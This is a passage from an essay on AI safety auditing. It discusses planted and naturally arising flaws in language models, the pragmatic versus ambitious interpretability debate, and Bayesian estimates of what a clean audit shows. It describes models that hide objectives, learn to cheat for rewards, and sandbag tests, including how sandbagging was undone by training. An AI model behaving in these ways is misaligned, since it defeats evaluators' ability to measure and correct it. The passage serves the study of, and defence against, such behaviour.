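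Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of a model, making it repeat itself in ordinary conversation, for instance. They re-examined 19 models from Szablewski's collection with the logit lens, a method that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The method revealed the planted habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Auditors who fail to find a flaw in a damaged model might therefore have found it in a healthy one. The result is a correlation in a small group of small models, but it shows that greater realism does not always make a flaw harder to find. Nobody can reliably use the success rate on planted flaws to estimate the rate on natural ones.

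A partial remedy is to produce the flaw the way people expect it to arise. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if two models acquire a flaw through roughly the same kind of training, their internal representations of it should roughly match. The paper therefore studies models that become misaligned after learning to cheat for rewards, without being trained directly in the wider misbehaviour. This is more convincing than planting a liking for Italian food, as long as the dangerous flaw does arise that way.

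Planted flaws are more useful for exposing weak methods than for certifying strong ones. An auditor who can't find a flaw that a colleague planted last week probably doesn't deserve much trust on harder ones. But, as with a run of clean tests, an auditor who found all of 14 independently planted flaws could claim with 95% confidence only a detection rate above 81%. She would have to find 299 in a row to claim a rate above 99%, and even then the claim would cover only flaws like the planted ones.

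### The dispute over how much to explain

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a model they should try to understand to find hidden flaws. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues for pragmatic interpretability. Barez and colleagues summarise his position as saying that researchers can have a large effect on safety without a full account of a model. On this view, researchers should choose tasks on today's models that stand in for future problems and use whatever method works best, even if it ignores the model's internals. Marks's game is one such task, and the steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a useful result without a full explanation.

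Leo Gao, whose sparse models closed strings with a circuit of 12 nodes, defends ambitious interpretability. Its supporters want to reverse-engineer the whole model, because a partial account can't exclude a hidden failure in the rest. Gao accepts that current methods are far from this goal. He proposes starting with fairly lenient tests of progress, such as whether a description of a feature predicts its activity and whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and making them stricter as methods improve. The two programmes overlap in his sparse models, which also serve a practical aim by offering developers a different way to build networks.

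On the evidence so far, Nanda's approach has the better record of finding particular flaws. Auditors found the hidden objective in Marks's study without a complete account of the model, and the best tools in AuditBench did not use model internals. But a pragmatic researcher can improve steadily on a set of proxy tasks without learning whether those tasks resemble the flaw that matters. Gao's supporters can argue that a real explanation of a mechanism is more likely to hold in situations nobody tested. His colleagues used such an explanation to predict, correctly, that long lists would make a model miscount its brackets.

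Critics doubt that either programme can show that a model has no dangerous flaw. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue from the time of GPT-4, a sceptic considered replacing a model with researchers' explanation of it and measuring how much of the model's ability to predict text survives. On a scale where crude word statistics score 0 and GPT-4 scores 100, the sceptic estimated that GPT-3.5 would score about 98. An explanation of GPT-4 that scored 90 might therefore describe only abilities that a weaker and less worrying model also had, and leave out everything that made GPT-4 more dangerous.

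A defender of the research replied that GPT-4 was probably much better in a few important places rather than slightly better at everything, so researchers could study those places directly and learn a lot from an explanation with a low overall score. This is a good defence of looking for known dangers, but it does not help with a danger that nobody has thought of. The defender conceded this, saying he was fairly pessimistic about ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features, which he thought would need a standard of about 99.9%. One of the best explanations then available accounted for 77% of the effect of a single attention head in GPT-2 small, and a more specific version accounted for only 30–40%.

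These figures are old, and the sceptic called his own estimate rough. Newer methods explain more, but the models have also become much more capable, so the dangerous abilities may again be in the last few per cent.

### Finding a fault and showing that there is none

An investigator can show that a fault exists with one example that other people can check, however she found it. A half-second delay led Freund to investigate, but his colleagues could confirm the fault by examining the library themselves. Similarly, an auditor who suspects that a model favours one country's interests can ask it about matched policies from several countries and let others repeat the comparison. A poor understanding of the rest of the model would not weaken her result.

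To show that no fault exists, she has to cover every place where one could be and be able to recognise it there. A clean audit is still evidence, but its strength depends on how many faults the audit would have caught. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden objective, and an audit catches 58% of such objectives without ever accusing an innocent model. The probability that a model with a clean result has one is

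0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

The audit has a little more than halved the risk. An audit that catches only 22% of flaws would leave the risk at about 8%, while one that catches 99% would reduce it to about 0.1%. Repeating an audit helps much less than these figures suggest if it keeps missing the same flaws. If one kind of prompt fails to reveal a model's hidden objective, similar prompts may well fail too, and asking a hundred times would add little.

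The rate in this calculation is also the number auditors know least about. The 58% comes from AuditBench, where every model had a flaw and the agent could make ten guesses. Auditors have no such figure for the flaws a new frontier model might have. Perfect access would not solve this, because an auditor could read every weight and still not recognise what is wrong with them.

Developers can sometimes remove a flaw without first finding it. After the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues reported that training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so the method was unreliable for identifying the ones that were. But a developer who only wants to measure the models' abilities accurately can train all of them without knowing which are sandbagging.

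The researchers caution that password-locked models may be unusually easy to correct this way. Training on other tasks, where the models were not sandbagging, did not work. The developer therefore needs a correct example from the situation in which the model misbehaves. She can write one for a chemistry test, but if a model deceives people only under rare conditions, she could write one only after discovering those conditions.
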